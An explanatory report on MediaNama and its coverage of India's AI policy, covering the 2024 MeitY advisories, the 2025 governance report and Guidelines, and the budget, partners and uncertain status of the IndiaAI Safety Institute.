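# MediaNama's coverage of India's AI governance guidelines and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

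## What is MediaNama, and what was India deciding about AI?

MediaNama is an Indian news site about technology policy. It covers laws, regulations and government decisions on telecoms, payments, online speech, privacy and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The journalist Nikhil Pahwa founded it in June 2008 and still edits it.

From January 2025, MediaNama covered the question of whether AI needs its own act of parliament, which the Indian government had answered in different ways for two years. For most of the period, the government preferred to steer the technology through principles, voluntary commitments and existing laws. In November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, released the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines. Within a year, the ministry was preparing a consultation on regulation. The consultation paper was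 about four weeks late on 6 December 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### The publication and its founder

Before starting MediaNama, Pahwa worked at ContentSutra, the Indian sister site of paidContent, a blog on the business of digital media. He joined in 2006, became editor after about six months and ran the site for another year and a half. In *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?* (Welsh, 2015), he said he started his own site because he wanted to cover everything digital, whereas paidContent focused on content. His model was "something like The Economist for the digital ecosystem in India", and he said he wanted to help that ecosystem grow in an open, fair and competitive way. He called the site fairly opinionated and said it took part in consultations, so MediaNama both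 reports on Indian technology policy consultations and argues in them.

Pahwa recalls in *Reasoned*, a series of essays on decisions in technology, that when he named the site's conference #NAMA, its main subject was still technology rather than technology policy. The emphasis has since shifted toward policy. The JGU Library, at O.P. Jindal Global University, recommends MediaNama to its students primarily as a source on technology policy, though its description also mentions company launches, venture funding, music and gaming. MediaNama publishes news, opinion, data and analysis. Publishing Next, an Indian publishing conference, describes MediaNama's readers as decision makers in the digital industry, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors, which makes it closer to a trade paper than to a general newspaper.

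MediaNama also holds events and publishes articles about them. At its privacy conference in Bangalore in October 2017, panels discussed algorithmic bias, fairness and the difficulty of regulating AI, and the reporter Aroon Deep covered the sessions in two articles. *Sunil Abraham and MediaNama*, a page on the policy analyst Sunil Abraham's website, lists both among the MediaNama reports that cite him. The conference took place more than seven years before the government published its first full report on regulating AI. A later conference series, PolicyNext, led to MediaNama articles on privacy, e-commerce rules and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products.

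Pahwa runs the business as well as the newsroom. In a CV, Pahwa (2025) lists profit and loss, hiring and new revenue among his duties as founder, and says that the company's training events have reached over 15,000 people across India. MediaNama also earns money from subscriptions, including a five-user licence held by the JGU Library. Pahwa told Welsh that MediaNama had always put profit ahead of scale, while most online publications in India lost money and had large backers or were looking for them. He also said that Google took about 85 percent of online advertising spending and that publishers typically waited 150 days after a campaign to be paid. In Newslaundry's *Nikhil Pahwa on how he balances activism and journalism* (2022), he argued for keeping media funding clean at a time when advertisers influence editorial decisions.

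Pahwa has interests in the AI industry. According to his CV, he founded Preasy.ai, advises the Singapore firm Clairva.ai and is an investor in Zoop, a social commerce and AI business. His website also offers company leaders private briefings on AI. These ties are relevant to judging the coverage, though they don't show that it leans towards industry.

In 2015 Pahwa took a sabbatical from MediaNama to campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Facebook was promoting Free Basics, a service that gave free access to a selection of sites, and the telecom regulator had asked the public 20 questions about net neutrality. Pahwa and a group of coders, lawyers and policy specialists built SaveTheInternet.in, which made it easy to send answers. By 24 April 2015 the regulator had received 1.1 million e-mails, and according to Pahwa's CV, over two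 million people took part in the campaign. The campaign won, and in August 2016 Pahwa and other volunteers turned it into a permanent digital rights group, the Internet Freedom Foundation. He chaired it until he left in 2018.

The foundation later criticised the AI policy that MediaNama was covering. Pahwa had left it about seven years earlier, so its criticism is not MediaNama's. But he was a founder of both, and he told Newslaundry that activism and journalism are two sides of the same coin.

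### Who makes AI policy in India

Several government bodies share power over AI policy in India, according to *India’s Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). The paper, written for the think tank Carnegie India, draws on interviews with seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars.

MeitY is the lead ministry for technology regulation. Ashwini Vaishnaw is its minister, and S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, is its senior civil servant. The Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, is responsible for consulting the other ministries and giving strategic guidance on AI regulation. MeitY convened a subcommittee that reported to the Principal Scientific Adviser. It had a draft report ready by November 2024, and the government published the subcommittee's work in January 2025.

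The Indian government funds AI through the IndiaAI Mission, a programme it launched in March 2024 with about 103 billion rupees ($1.3 billion) over five years. The programme pays for computing power, AI models, datasets, training and work on safe and trustworthy AI. The IndiaAI Safety Institute later became part of it.

Industry regulators also have a say. Mohanty and Sahu expected the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India to shape the rules on AI in their fields. They also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to be highly influential, because both work across ministries. Parliament monitors policy from outside the executive. Its committee on communications and information technology, before which Pahwa has testified three times, presented a report on AI's impact across government on 30 March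 2026 (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026).

These bodies disagreed. MeitY favoured what officials call a light touch, with few binding duties on those who build or use AI. A member of the prime minister's economic advisory council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and one official involved in AI policy told Mohanty and Sahu that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. The interviewees were anonymous, so nobody can tell how much influence each had, but the disagreement helps explain why the government's public position kept changing.

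### Acts, rules, advisories and guidelines

Much of the argument over Indian AI policy depends on what kind of document the government has issued. Statutes are acts of parliament, which courts can enforce. India's main statute for the internet is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). Parliament passed another statute, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023.

Rules fill in the detail of an act. The government writes them under a power that the act grants, and they are also binding if they stay within that power. An act can depend on rules to take effect. *Technology Law & Policy 2026*, a review by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, says the government put the 2023 data protection act into operation only through rules of November 2025, in phases that run to May 2027. The important rules for online platforms are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines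 and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. They are binding rules under the IT Act, despite the word "guidelines" in their title. "Intermediary" is the act's term for a service that carries or hosts what other people post. The act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for their users' content if they take the care the law demands.

Because the government can amend rules without a new act, India has regulated parts of AI while saying that it had no AI law. In February 2026 it changed the IT Rules to define synthetic content and make platforms remove it within three hours of a competent authority or a court flagging it, as The Pioneer reported in *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

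An advisory is a weaker instrument, a letter in which a ministry explains existing law and tells companies how it expects them to behave. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *India's foray into regulating AI*, both say that advisories have no statutory force. But in a February 2024 reply to the upper house of parliament, the government said that platforms ignoring a December 2023 advisory would be in breach of the IT Rules (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Both positions can be true, because a duty that an advisory repeats from the rules is already enforceable. If the ministry adds a new demand, a company can ask which law supports it.

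The November 2025 guidelines are recommendations, so nobody can prosecute a company merely for ignoring them. They become enforceable only if the government or a regulator later writes them into binding rules, or if a buyer writes them into a contract.

### From "no law" to prior permission and back

On 5 April 2023 Vaishnaw told parliament that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence". The minister was answering a question from the MP Shyam Singh Yadav, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. A few days earlier Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation. In his written reply, Vaishnaw conceded that AI carried ethical concerns and risks. He cited efforts to standardise responsible AI and papers by NITI Aayog, the government's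 policy think tank, Deccan Herald reported in *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*.

The position lasted about two months. By the summer, MeitY was signalling that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. PTI's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called the change a U-turn. MeitY's blueprint for the act mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. The act had not been passed by late 2024, when the ministry was weighing amendments to the IT Act as a quicker route.

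Meanwhile, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) had become a political worry, and MeitY responded with advisories. In November 2023 it asked the largest social media platforms to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. In December it reminded all intermediaries of their duties under the IT Rules.

MeitY's next letter, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), went much further. Issued on 1 March 2024, it required companies to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users in India AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to label the output as possibly wrong. With a general election weeks away, platforms also had to ensure that their systems allowed no bias and no threat to the electoral process. Companies whose tools could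 produce deepfakes had to mark the output with a permanent identifier that could be used to trace its creator. The requirements took effect immediately, and companies had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

Sinha links the timing to a dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini had been asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said its answer broke the intermediary rules and criminal law.

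Founders of AI companies protested immediately. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the media law site IPRMENTLAW, and several startups complained that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approvals. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the advisory covered only "significant" platforms and not startups. He then described permission as a kind of insurance that could protect a company from liability if it released an undertested model and the model caused harm.

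Sinha found that explanation hard to reconcile with the law. The advisory cited no power to demand prior approval, and no provision let the government protect a platform that was breaking the law. If permission was meant as protection, it was odd to deny it to startups. No statute or rule defined "undertested" or "unreliable", so a company could not know whether it needed permission.

On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the status reports. It kept the labels for unreliable models, the warning about elections and the threat of prosecution. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists eight recipients, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Microsoft. Mohanty and Sahu found the new version still in force that November. Accounts often say that the government withdrew the advisory, but this is true only of the 1 March text.

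Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick reversal as a sign of agility, while Sinha, writing before the reversal, called the advisory ill-conceived and poorly drafted. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. That may be so, though the account suits the ministry, and the letter carries the name and signature of its own cyber law group. The government had tried to require prior approval for AI models without a law authorizing it, and dropped the requirement in two weeks.

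### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | MeitY asks large social media platforms to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint. |
| 26 December 2023 | MeitY reminds all intermediaries of their duties under the IT Rules. |
| 1 March 2024 | MeitY tells platforms to seek permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models. |
| March 2024 | The government launches the IndiaAI Mission. |
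| 15 March 2024 | MeitY issues a new advisory without the permission requirement. |
| 6 January 2025 | The government publishes the subcommittee's report on AI governance for comment. |
| January 2025 | The government announces the IndiaAI Safety Institute. |
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY releases the India AI Governance Guidelines. |
| February 2026 | The government amends the IT Rules to cover synthetic content. |
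| 3 July 2026 | Krishnan says that the time has probably come to look at separate AI legislation. |
| 8 October 2026 | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. |
| 6 December 2026 | The Hindustan Times reports that the paper is late and that MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models. |

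## What did the January 2025 report propose, and what had changed by November?

In January 2025 an expert subcommittee advised the Indian government to govern AI by coordinating existing regulators, enforcing existing laws and asking companies for voluntary commitments. The November 2025 Guidelines kept most of this plan but put more emphasis on innovation, moved from the planned Digital India Act to amending current laws, and proposed a way to divide liability among the companies that build and use AI.

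### The January report

In 2023 the government formed an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", according to IndiaAI, the IndiaAI Mission's website. A subcommittee was formed on 9 November 2023 to draft the recommendations. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university, chaired it. The Hindustan Times (2025) had reported on the contents of the subcommittee's report in October 2024, more than two months before MeitY released it.

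The subcommittee proposed eight principles. The lawyers Rishikaa and Singh (2025) list them in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* as transparency; accountability; safety, reliability and robustness; privacy and security; fairness and non-discrimination; human-centred values and "do no harm"; inclusive and sustainable innovation; and digital-by-design governance. Digital-by-design governance means using technology to regulate AI systems and check that they comply with the law.

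To apply the principles, the subcommittee wanted regulators to examine AI systems during development, deployment and "diffusion", its word for the long-term effects of wide use. It also wanted them to consider everyone involved, from the people whose data trains a model to the end user, so that they could divide responsibility more clearly. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, a legal summary, the subcommittee's techno-legal proposals included digital tokens modelled on MeitY's system for recording consent. The tokens could give each participant a permanent identity, so that investigators could trace who had done what and establish a chain of liability. The subcommittee wanted periodic reviews of such tools to protect privacy and free speech.

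The report also looked for gaps in existing law. The subcommittee thought that the IT Act and the criminal code already covered malicious deepfakes, but that India lacked good technical means of detecting and removing them quickly. It found that cybersecurity rules applied to AI but needed strengthening. It considered the copyright exceptions in Indian law too narrow to cover most training on protected works, and asked the public what safeguards rights holders needed. The summaries differ on discrimination. Rishikaa and Singh say the subcommittee left open whether current law is adequate, while Mondaq presents the law as inadequate.

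The subcommittee made six recommendations:

1. MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser should set up an inter-ministerial committee to coordinate the regulators and departments that deal with AI. It would include officials and outside experts from industry and academia.
2. MeitY should house a technical secretariat to advise the committee, map the Indian AI industry, assess risks and find regulatory gaps.
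3. The secretariat should run a database of AI incidents, such as system failures, privacy violations and discriminatory decisions.
4. The secretariat should persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency. These could include publishing model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.
5. The government should examine technical tools for tracing AI content and enforcing the law, such as watermarks and labels.
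6. A sub-group should work with MeitY on AI provisions for the proposed Digital India Act, including better ways of handling complaints.

The subcommittee advised against giving the committee or the secretariat statutory powers at that stage, so neither could have compelled companies to act. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a note from a US-India business forum, welcomed this light-touch approach and described the incident database as a way to encourage reporting without penalising those who report. It also pointed out that MeitY lacked the capacity for the secretariat's work and would need outside hires and consultants. Rishikaa and Singh were more critical. They found no timetable, no discussion of other countries' experience and no explanation of how the committee and secretariat would work together. They also noted that the Digital India Act, on which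 the sixth recommendation depended, had made no significant progress since consultation meetings in March and May 2023.

### The consultation

MeitY gave the public until 27 January 2025 to comment, then extended the deadline to 27 February. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), the digital rights group Pahwa co-founded, said it and other groups had pressed for the extension. It still objected that MeitY took comments only through an online form and published its documents only in English. The foundation asked for public hearings, consultation in several languages and publication of every submission.

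The foundation mainly wanted binding rules, arguing that ethical principles remain aspirations if nobody enforces them. It called for legislation requiring external audits and assessments of an algorithm's impact. High-risk uses, such as policing and welfare, would face stricter rules than simple chatbots, as they do in the European Union. The foundation also wanted the law to cover the algorithms that allocate work and set pay for delivery riders and drivers, as well as "proxy discrimination", in which a system treats people differently based on data that stands in for caste or religion.

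IT for Change, another civil society organisation, asked for a human rights approach to AI. On deepfakes, it recommended borrowing from the EU's AI Act, which requires those who deploy systems that generate deepfakes to disclose it.

The Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, wanted the government to find out which central and state laws already applied to AI, and whether regulators could enforce them, before turning to techno-legal tools. It cited a blockchain land registry in Andhra Pradesh, which had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The centre also feared that experts from industry would capture the technical secretariat. It suggested limiting their share of seats, requiring them to disclose their affiliations and including civil society.

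The centre criticised the incident database for recording harm only after it had happened. It asked for risk assessments before deployment and for researchers and civil society to have access to the data. It also suggested audits, which its own survey indicated were already common, with 77 percent of the healthcare institutions and 64 percent of the technology companies surveyed auditing or evaluating their data privacy and security.

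The Centre for Internet & Society asked the subcommittee to define AI at the outset. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) proposed replacing the term with "advanced machine learning". It argued that such applications had existed for 30 years and that many of the concerns attributed to AI are common to digital technology. If this is right, there is less reason to write rules specifically for AI.

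The number of responses is uncertain. On 19 March 2025 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament that the ministry had received over 100 suggestions, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed*. The Guidelines report more than 2,500 submissions, from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. Late responses probably don't explain the difference, because the consultation had closed three weeks before Prasada spoke. The first figure may be for distinct proposals and the second for individual forms, but the government has not said so. Publishing the submissions, as the Internet Freedom Foundation asked, would settle the question.

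### MediaNama's story on governance boards

On 12 March 2025, two weeks after the consultation closed, MediaNama published *MeitY Recommends AI Governance Board, Ethics Committee and Audits* (Pandey, 2025), which readers could easily connect with the January report. Pandey wrote that MeitY wanted government bodies to have a dedicated board to review and authorise AI applications.

The recommendation came from a different document, MeitY's *Empowering Public Sector Leadership* (2025), which the ministry launched on 6 March. A news item from the time, *Government proposes dedicated AI Governance Board to oversee application approvals*, names it as the source of the board proposal. The document is a training framework that sorts officials into policymakers, programme managers and project staff, and sets out the skills each group needs to buy, run and oversee AI systems.

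The board is therefore separate from the inter-ministerial committee of the January report. Pandey's headline correctly describes the proposal as limited to the public sector. MeitY was recommending prior approval for the government's own use of AI, which is much narrower than its attempt a year earlier to require permission for AI models offered by private companies.

### The November Guidelines

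MeitY appointed a new committee in July 2025 to review the comments and draft the final text. Ravindran chaired it, and two other members of the January subcommittee returned: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology group iSPIRT. The committee also included MeitY officials, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie India study of who makes AI policy. None of the eleven listed members represented a digital rights group. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* cite a paper by Mohanty on self-regulation and one by iSPIRT on techno-legal regulation, so the committee drew partly on its members' own arguments.

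The committee took its seven principles, or sutras, from a report that a Reserve Bank of India committee had written for the financial sector in August 2025, and adapted them for the whole economy:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** people will not adopt AI widely without trust in the technology and the institutions behind it.
- **People First:** humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible.
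- **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution.
- **Fairness and Equity:** systems should not discriminate, especially against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** responsibility should depend on an organisation's function, the risk of harm and the care required of it.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations of how a system works.
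- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of problems and use resources sparingly.

The committee's recommendations fall under six pillars. Two of them, infrastructure and capacity building, are about expanding the use of AI. The committee recommended tax rebates and loans to help small firms adopt AI, and more training for officials and police. It reported that the government was already offering startups and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

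The other pillars are policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. The committee found that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", but called for an urgent review of existing ones. For example, it wanted the government to check whether the law against prenatal sex selection covered AI that could reveal the sex of a foetus from medical scans. It also recommended an Indian system for classifying risks, based on evidence of actual harm, with particular attention to children and women. In critical sectors, it wanted human oversight, or automatic circuit breakers where a person could not react in time, as in high-speed trading.

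The committee favoured a graded liability system, in which a company's responsibility would depend on what it did, how much risk it could expect and whether it took due care. The Guidelines contain no scale of penalties or formula for weighing these factors. The committee left those details for later, listing clear liability rules among the short-term tasks in its action plan. It noted that the Reserve Bank's committee had recommended tolerance for a first or one-off error in finance, but it did not propose a general exemption and added that the rule of law was paramount.

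MediaNama also emphasised liability. The day after the release, it published an explainer by Azdhan (2025), *What MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines Say About Liability, Regulation & Responsible Innovation*. The film-industry digest Creative First reprinted the headline and opening sentence, which give some idea of the explainer's focus. The headline covers the accountability and regulation pillars and the third sutra, and leaves out infrastructure, training and the new institutions. This suits MediaNama's readers in companies and law firms, who need to know what the government might require of them. The opening sentence takes its description of the framework word for word from the Principal Scientific Adviser's preface: it "balances AI innovation with accountability, and progress with safety".

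The committee cited a MediaNama article by Aakriti Bansal from 1 May 2025 about a new government committee on AI and copyright.

Because voluntary measures have no legal force, the committee suggested rewards for companies that adopt them, such as official certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. It expected pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings to help enforce the measures. Regulators could later make some of them compulsory. The Internet Freedom Foundation had argued that such self-regulation would leave gaps in accountability, and the dispute continued after the Guidelines came out.

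The action plan has short-, medium- and long-term stages but no calendar dates. New institutions, a risk framework and a circular listing the applicable laws come first, followed by common standards, a working incident database and legal amendments. The long-term stage includes adopting new laws for emerging risks, so the committee had not ruled out legislation.

### What changed between the two documents

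All six of the January recommendations have a counterpart in the Guidelines.

| January recommendation | November version |
|---|---|
| Inter-ministerial committee | A small, permanent AI Governance Group under the Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Technical secretariat | A Technology & Policy Expert Committee, with technical support from the IndiaAI Safety Institute |
| Incident database | A national database linked to local ones, open to reports from individuals as well as organisations |
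| Voluntary transparency commitments | Voluntary codes, standards and audits, with incentives |
| Technical tools | Similar tools, with a call for global standards on authenticating content |
| Provisions in a Digital India Act | Amendments to the IT Act and other existing laws |

The most important institutional change was to limit outside experts to an advisory role. The January subcommittee wanted experts from industry and academia on the main coordinating body, but by November the suggested members of the AI Governance Group were all ministries, regulators and public advisory bodies. This partly addresses the Centre for Internet & Society's worry about industry influence, but civil society gained no reserved place either. By 2026 the government had set up a body to coordinate AI policy across ministries, as Inc42 reported in *Centre Sets Up AI Governance Body To Align Policy Across Ministries*.

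People who commented on the January report got some of what they wanted. The Guidelines have annexes that match existing laws to seven kinds of AI harm and describe the approaches of 13 foreign jurisdictions. But audits stayed voluntary, and the plan for the incident database includes confidential reports and classified intelligence but doesn't promise researchers access.

Press coverage suggests a larger change, from minimising risk to promoting innovation. In January, Storyboard18 headlined its *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) with the statement that regulation should "minimise the risk of harm". In November, LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called the new text a "significantly changed revision". The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), instead saw continuity, with the Guidelines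 putting the January recommendations into operation.

The November guidelines no longer name "do no harm" or privacy as principles, and they rank innovation above restraint. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, lists this priority without qualification in its key takeaways. Its fuller account of the sutra keeps the condition "all other things being equal", which makes the principle closer to a tie-breaker. The committee also told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

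The position on copyright changed in substance. In January, the subcommittee stressed how little the law allowed and asked about protection for rights holders. In November, the committee supported an approach that would let companies mine text and data to train models, with safeguards for copyright owners.

The method of regulation changed much less. USISPF had already described the January report as light-touch, and neither document proposed an AI regulator with statutory powers. According to the Guidelines, both committees had the task of promoting innovation while mitigating risk. The press was right about the emphasis, but the government had no earlier plan for strict regulation to abandon.

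### Example: a deepfake of a real person

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI video tool to show a well-known businesswoman recommending a fake investment, and posts the clip on a social media platform. The Guidelines treat the fraudster, the platform and the company that made the tool differently.

The law is clearest on the fraudster. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes using a computer to cheat by impersonation. The criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, also covers impersonation, forgery and defamation. These offences apply whether or not the fraudster used AI.

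The platform keeps its safe harbour under section 79 of the IT Act only if it did not start the transmission, choose who received the clip or alter the clip. It must also have met its duties of care, which include acting against unlawful content.

The toolmaker's legal position is uncertain. The committee thought that safe harbour would probably not cover many systems that generate or modify content. Even without that immunity, the businesswoman would still have to show that the company had broken a law. Under graded liability, a company that let users animate any stranger's face without checks would presumably bear more responsibility than one that tried to prevent impersonation. The committee wanted the IT Act amended to settle such cases. Data protection law might also apply if the company had trained its model on her personal data without consent, though the committee considered the treatment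 of publicly available data unresolved.

Under the Guidelines alone, watermarking the clip, attaching a record of its origin and reporting the incident to the national database would all be voluntary. The committee acknowledged that malicious users can get around watermarks and that tracing content can threaten privacy.

The rules on labels became stricter on 20 February 2026, three and a half months after the Guidelines appeared, when the amended IT Rules began requiring platforms to label synthetic content clearly. That month, PIB still listed the national incident reporting system as a recommendation.

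## What is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, and what has it done?

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is a government research body meant to test AI systems, develop standards and organise safety research across India. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it in January 2025. By October 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was funding 13 safety projects, but its chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still spoke of the institute as something to be formally set up in the future. At that point India mostly had research grants, several of them older than the institute.

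### What an AI safety institute does

AI safety institutes test AI models for risk and develop the science of measuring them, according to the summary at the top of the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Britain's institute opened in November 2023, and MPs soon called its team of researchers "impressive and growing" but worried that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The same worry applies to any institute without legal powers, which can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

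### From consultation to announcement

Policy researchers in India took up the idea in 2024. In June, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) compared different countries' approaches and examined whether India needed an institute too. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an argument that a national institute could supply expertise the government might lack in testing and assessing AI systems.

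That October, the government held a consultation with people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies on the planned institute's framework, scope and operating model, according to a December 2024 ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024). Some groups also sent written comments. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, addressed its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) to Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission.

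Later that month, Sahiba (2024), who works at the technology policy think tank The Dialogue, argued in *India’s AI Safety Institute* for an advisory body with a hub-and-spoke structure. The government adopted that structure, and the mandate it later published is also advisory.

S. Krishnan, the IT secretary, said at a Microsoft event in Bangalore that AI safety institutes seemed to be "the flavour of the day across the world" and that India was trying to set one up "to understand this better". Security Today reported the remarks in *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon*.

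Vaishnaw made the announcement on 30 January 2025, the date in NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), an event notice from the government's e-governance division. Most of his other news that day was about building AI. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) reports that he said cloud companies would make more than 18,000 GPUs available, and that he invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses.

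The government added a safety institute to its plans while the public was still commenting on the January report, whose six recommendations did not include one.

### The hub, the partners and their powers

In the hub-and-spoke design, a small centre inside the IndiaAI Mission assigns work to partner institutions. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" within its organisation. The centre decides what each cell does, based on the partner's expertise and what it offered in its application, and can change the assignment as needs change. IndiaAI describes the cells as the institute's "decentralised capacity". The institute can therefore do little technical work until it has partners.

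IndiaAI gives the institute four tasks:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce AI risks
- frameworks, guidelines and best practices for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for the next generation of AI systems

None of the four includes the power to license models, demand information from developers or impose penalties. The January subcommittee had taken the same approach to the bodies it proposed.

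The government's main argument for having its own institute was that India needed Indian tools. It wanted research based on Indian datasets and suited to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. A foreign institute has little reason to test how chatbots answer questions in Marathi, for example.

IndiaAI opened a call for partners on 9 May 2025 and extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Universities, research organisations, government agencies, companies, trusts and startups could apply if they had expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. Each could submit only one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint applications with a clear division of roles.

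The eligibility conditions do not exclude companies that develop AI, so a developer's cell could work on tests that its own products would have to pass. The Centre for Internet & Society's concern about industry capture therefore applies to the institute too.

### Money and projects

The government supports partners through grants-in-aid. The money comes from the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, the part of the IndiaAI Mission to which the institute belongs, and the pillar is small. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) reproduces the mission's five-year budget:

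| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Five-year budget (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 45,634 |
| Innovation centre, which develops AI models | 19,714 |
| Startup financing | 19,425 |
| Skills | 8,829 |
| Application development | 6,891 |
| Datasets | 1,996 |
| Overheads and contingency | 1,027 |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 205 |

The safety pillar gets about 0.2 percent of the mission's total budget, or roughly $2.5 million, and the mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency. If the whole amount went to the 13 projects, each would receive less than 16 million rupees (about $190,000) on average, with nothing left for the institute's centre. The cabinet approved the budget before the government announced an institute, so the pillar may have received more since. But on these figures, the pillar could not pay for a large testing team.

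IndiaAI had chosen eight of the projects before Vaishnaw's announcement. Their subjects include explainable AI (methods for showing why a system reached a decision), testing for AI governance and tools for auditing algorithms. By then, IndiaAI had also invited second-round proposals on watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection.

The second round produced the other five. Among those that Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for deepfake detection* describes are:

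- **AI Vishleshak**, in which IIT Mandi is working with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh to detect audio and video deepfakes and forged signatures.
- **A voice deepfake detector** from IIT Kharagpur, designed to work in real time.
- **A study of gender bias** in language models used in agriculture, by Digital Futures Lab and Karya, who also plan to publish data that others can use for benchmarking.
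- **Anvil**, a tool from the company Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad that attacks language models and other generative systems to find their weaknesses.

These projects address harms already common in India, such as voice-cloning fraud. Anvil is closest to the British institute's work, though building a testing tool is only a first step towards testing the leading models.

### What the Guidelines added

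Under the November 2025 plan, the institute would support the AI Governance Group and its expert committee with what the *India AI Governance Guidelines* call "technical validation & safety research". According to BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework*, the institute would test and evaluate AI systems, develop standards and represent India in global safety forums.

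This was a bigger job than the one IndiaAI had described in its call for partners, which was to develop benchmarks and measurement systems. Universities can do that work on their own schedule, but testing other people's systems requires permanent staff, computing power and the cooperation of developers.

The institute would also need other bodies to act on its findings. If it found a dangerous fault in a bank's lending model, it could not order the bank to withdraw the model, so the Reserve Bank of India would have to do that under its existing powers. For a general-purpose chatbot, there may be no obvious regulator. According to Creative First's summary, the Guidelines' drafting committee acknowledged that regulatory capacity is limited and that there is no dedicated regulator for emerging technologies.

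### Does the institute exist?

Officials have described the institute's status inconsistently since the announcement:

| Date | Official description |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Vaishnaw announces "the setting up" of the institute. |
| May 2025 | IndiaAI, in its call for partners, says the institute "has been established". |
| February 2026 | The government's press office, PIB, lists it among new institutions whose establishment the Guidelines recommend. |
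| March 2026 | The parliamentary committee, drawing on MeitY's evidence, says it "has been launched" and "will be set up" with partners. |
| October 2026 | Shrivastava says the mission will add projects after the institute's formal constitution. |

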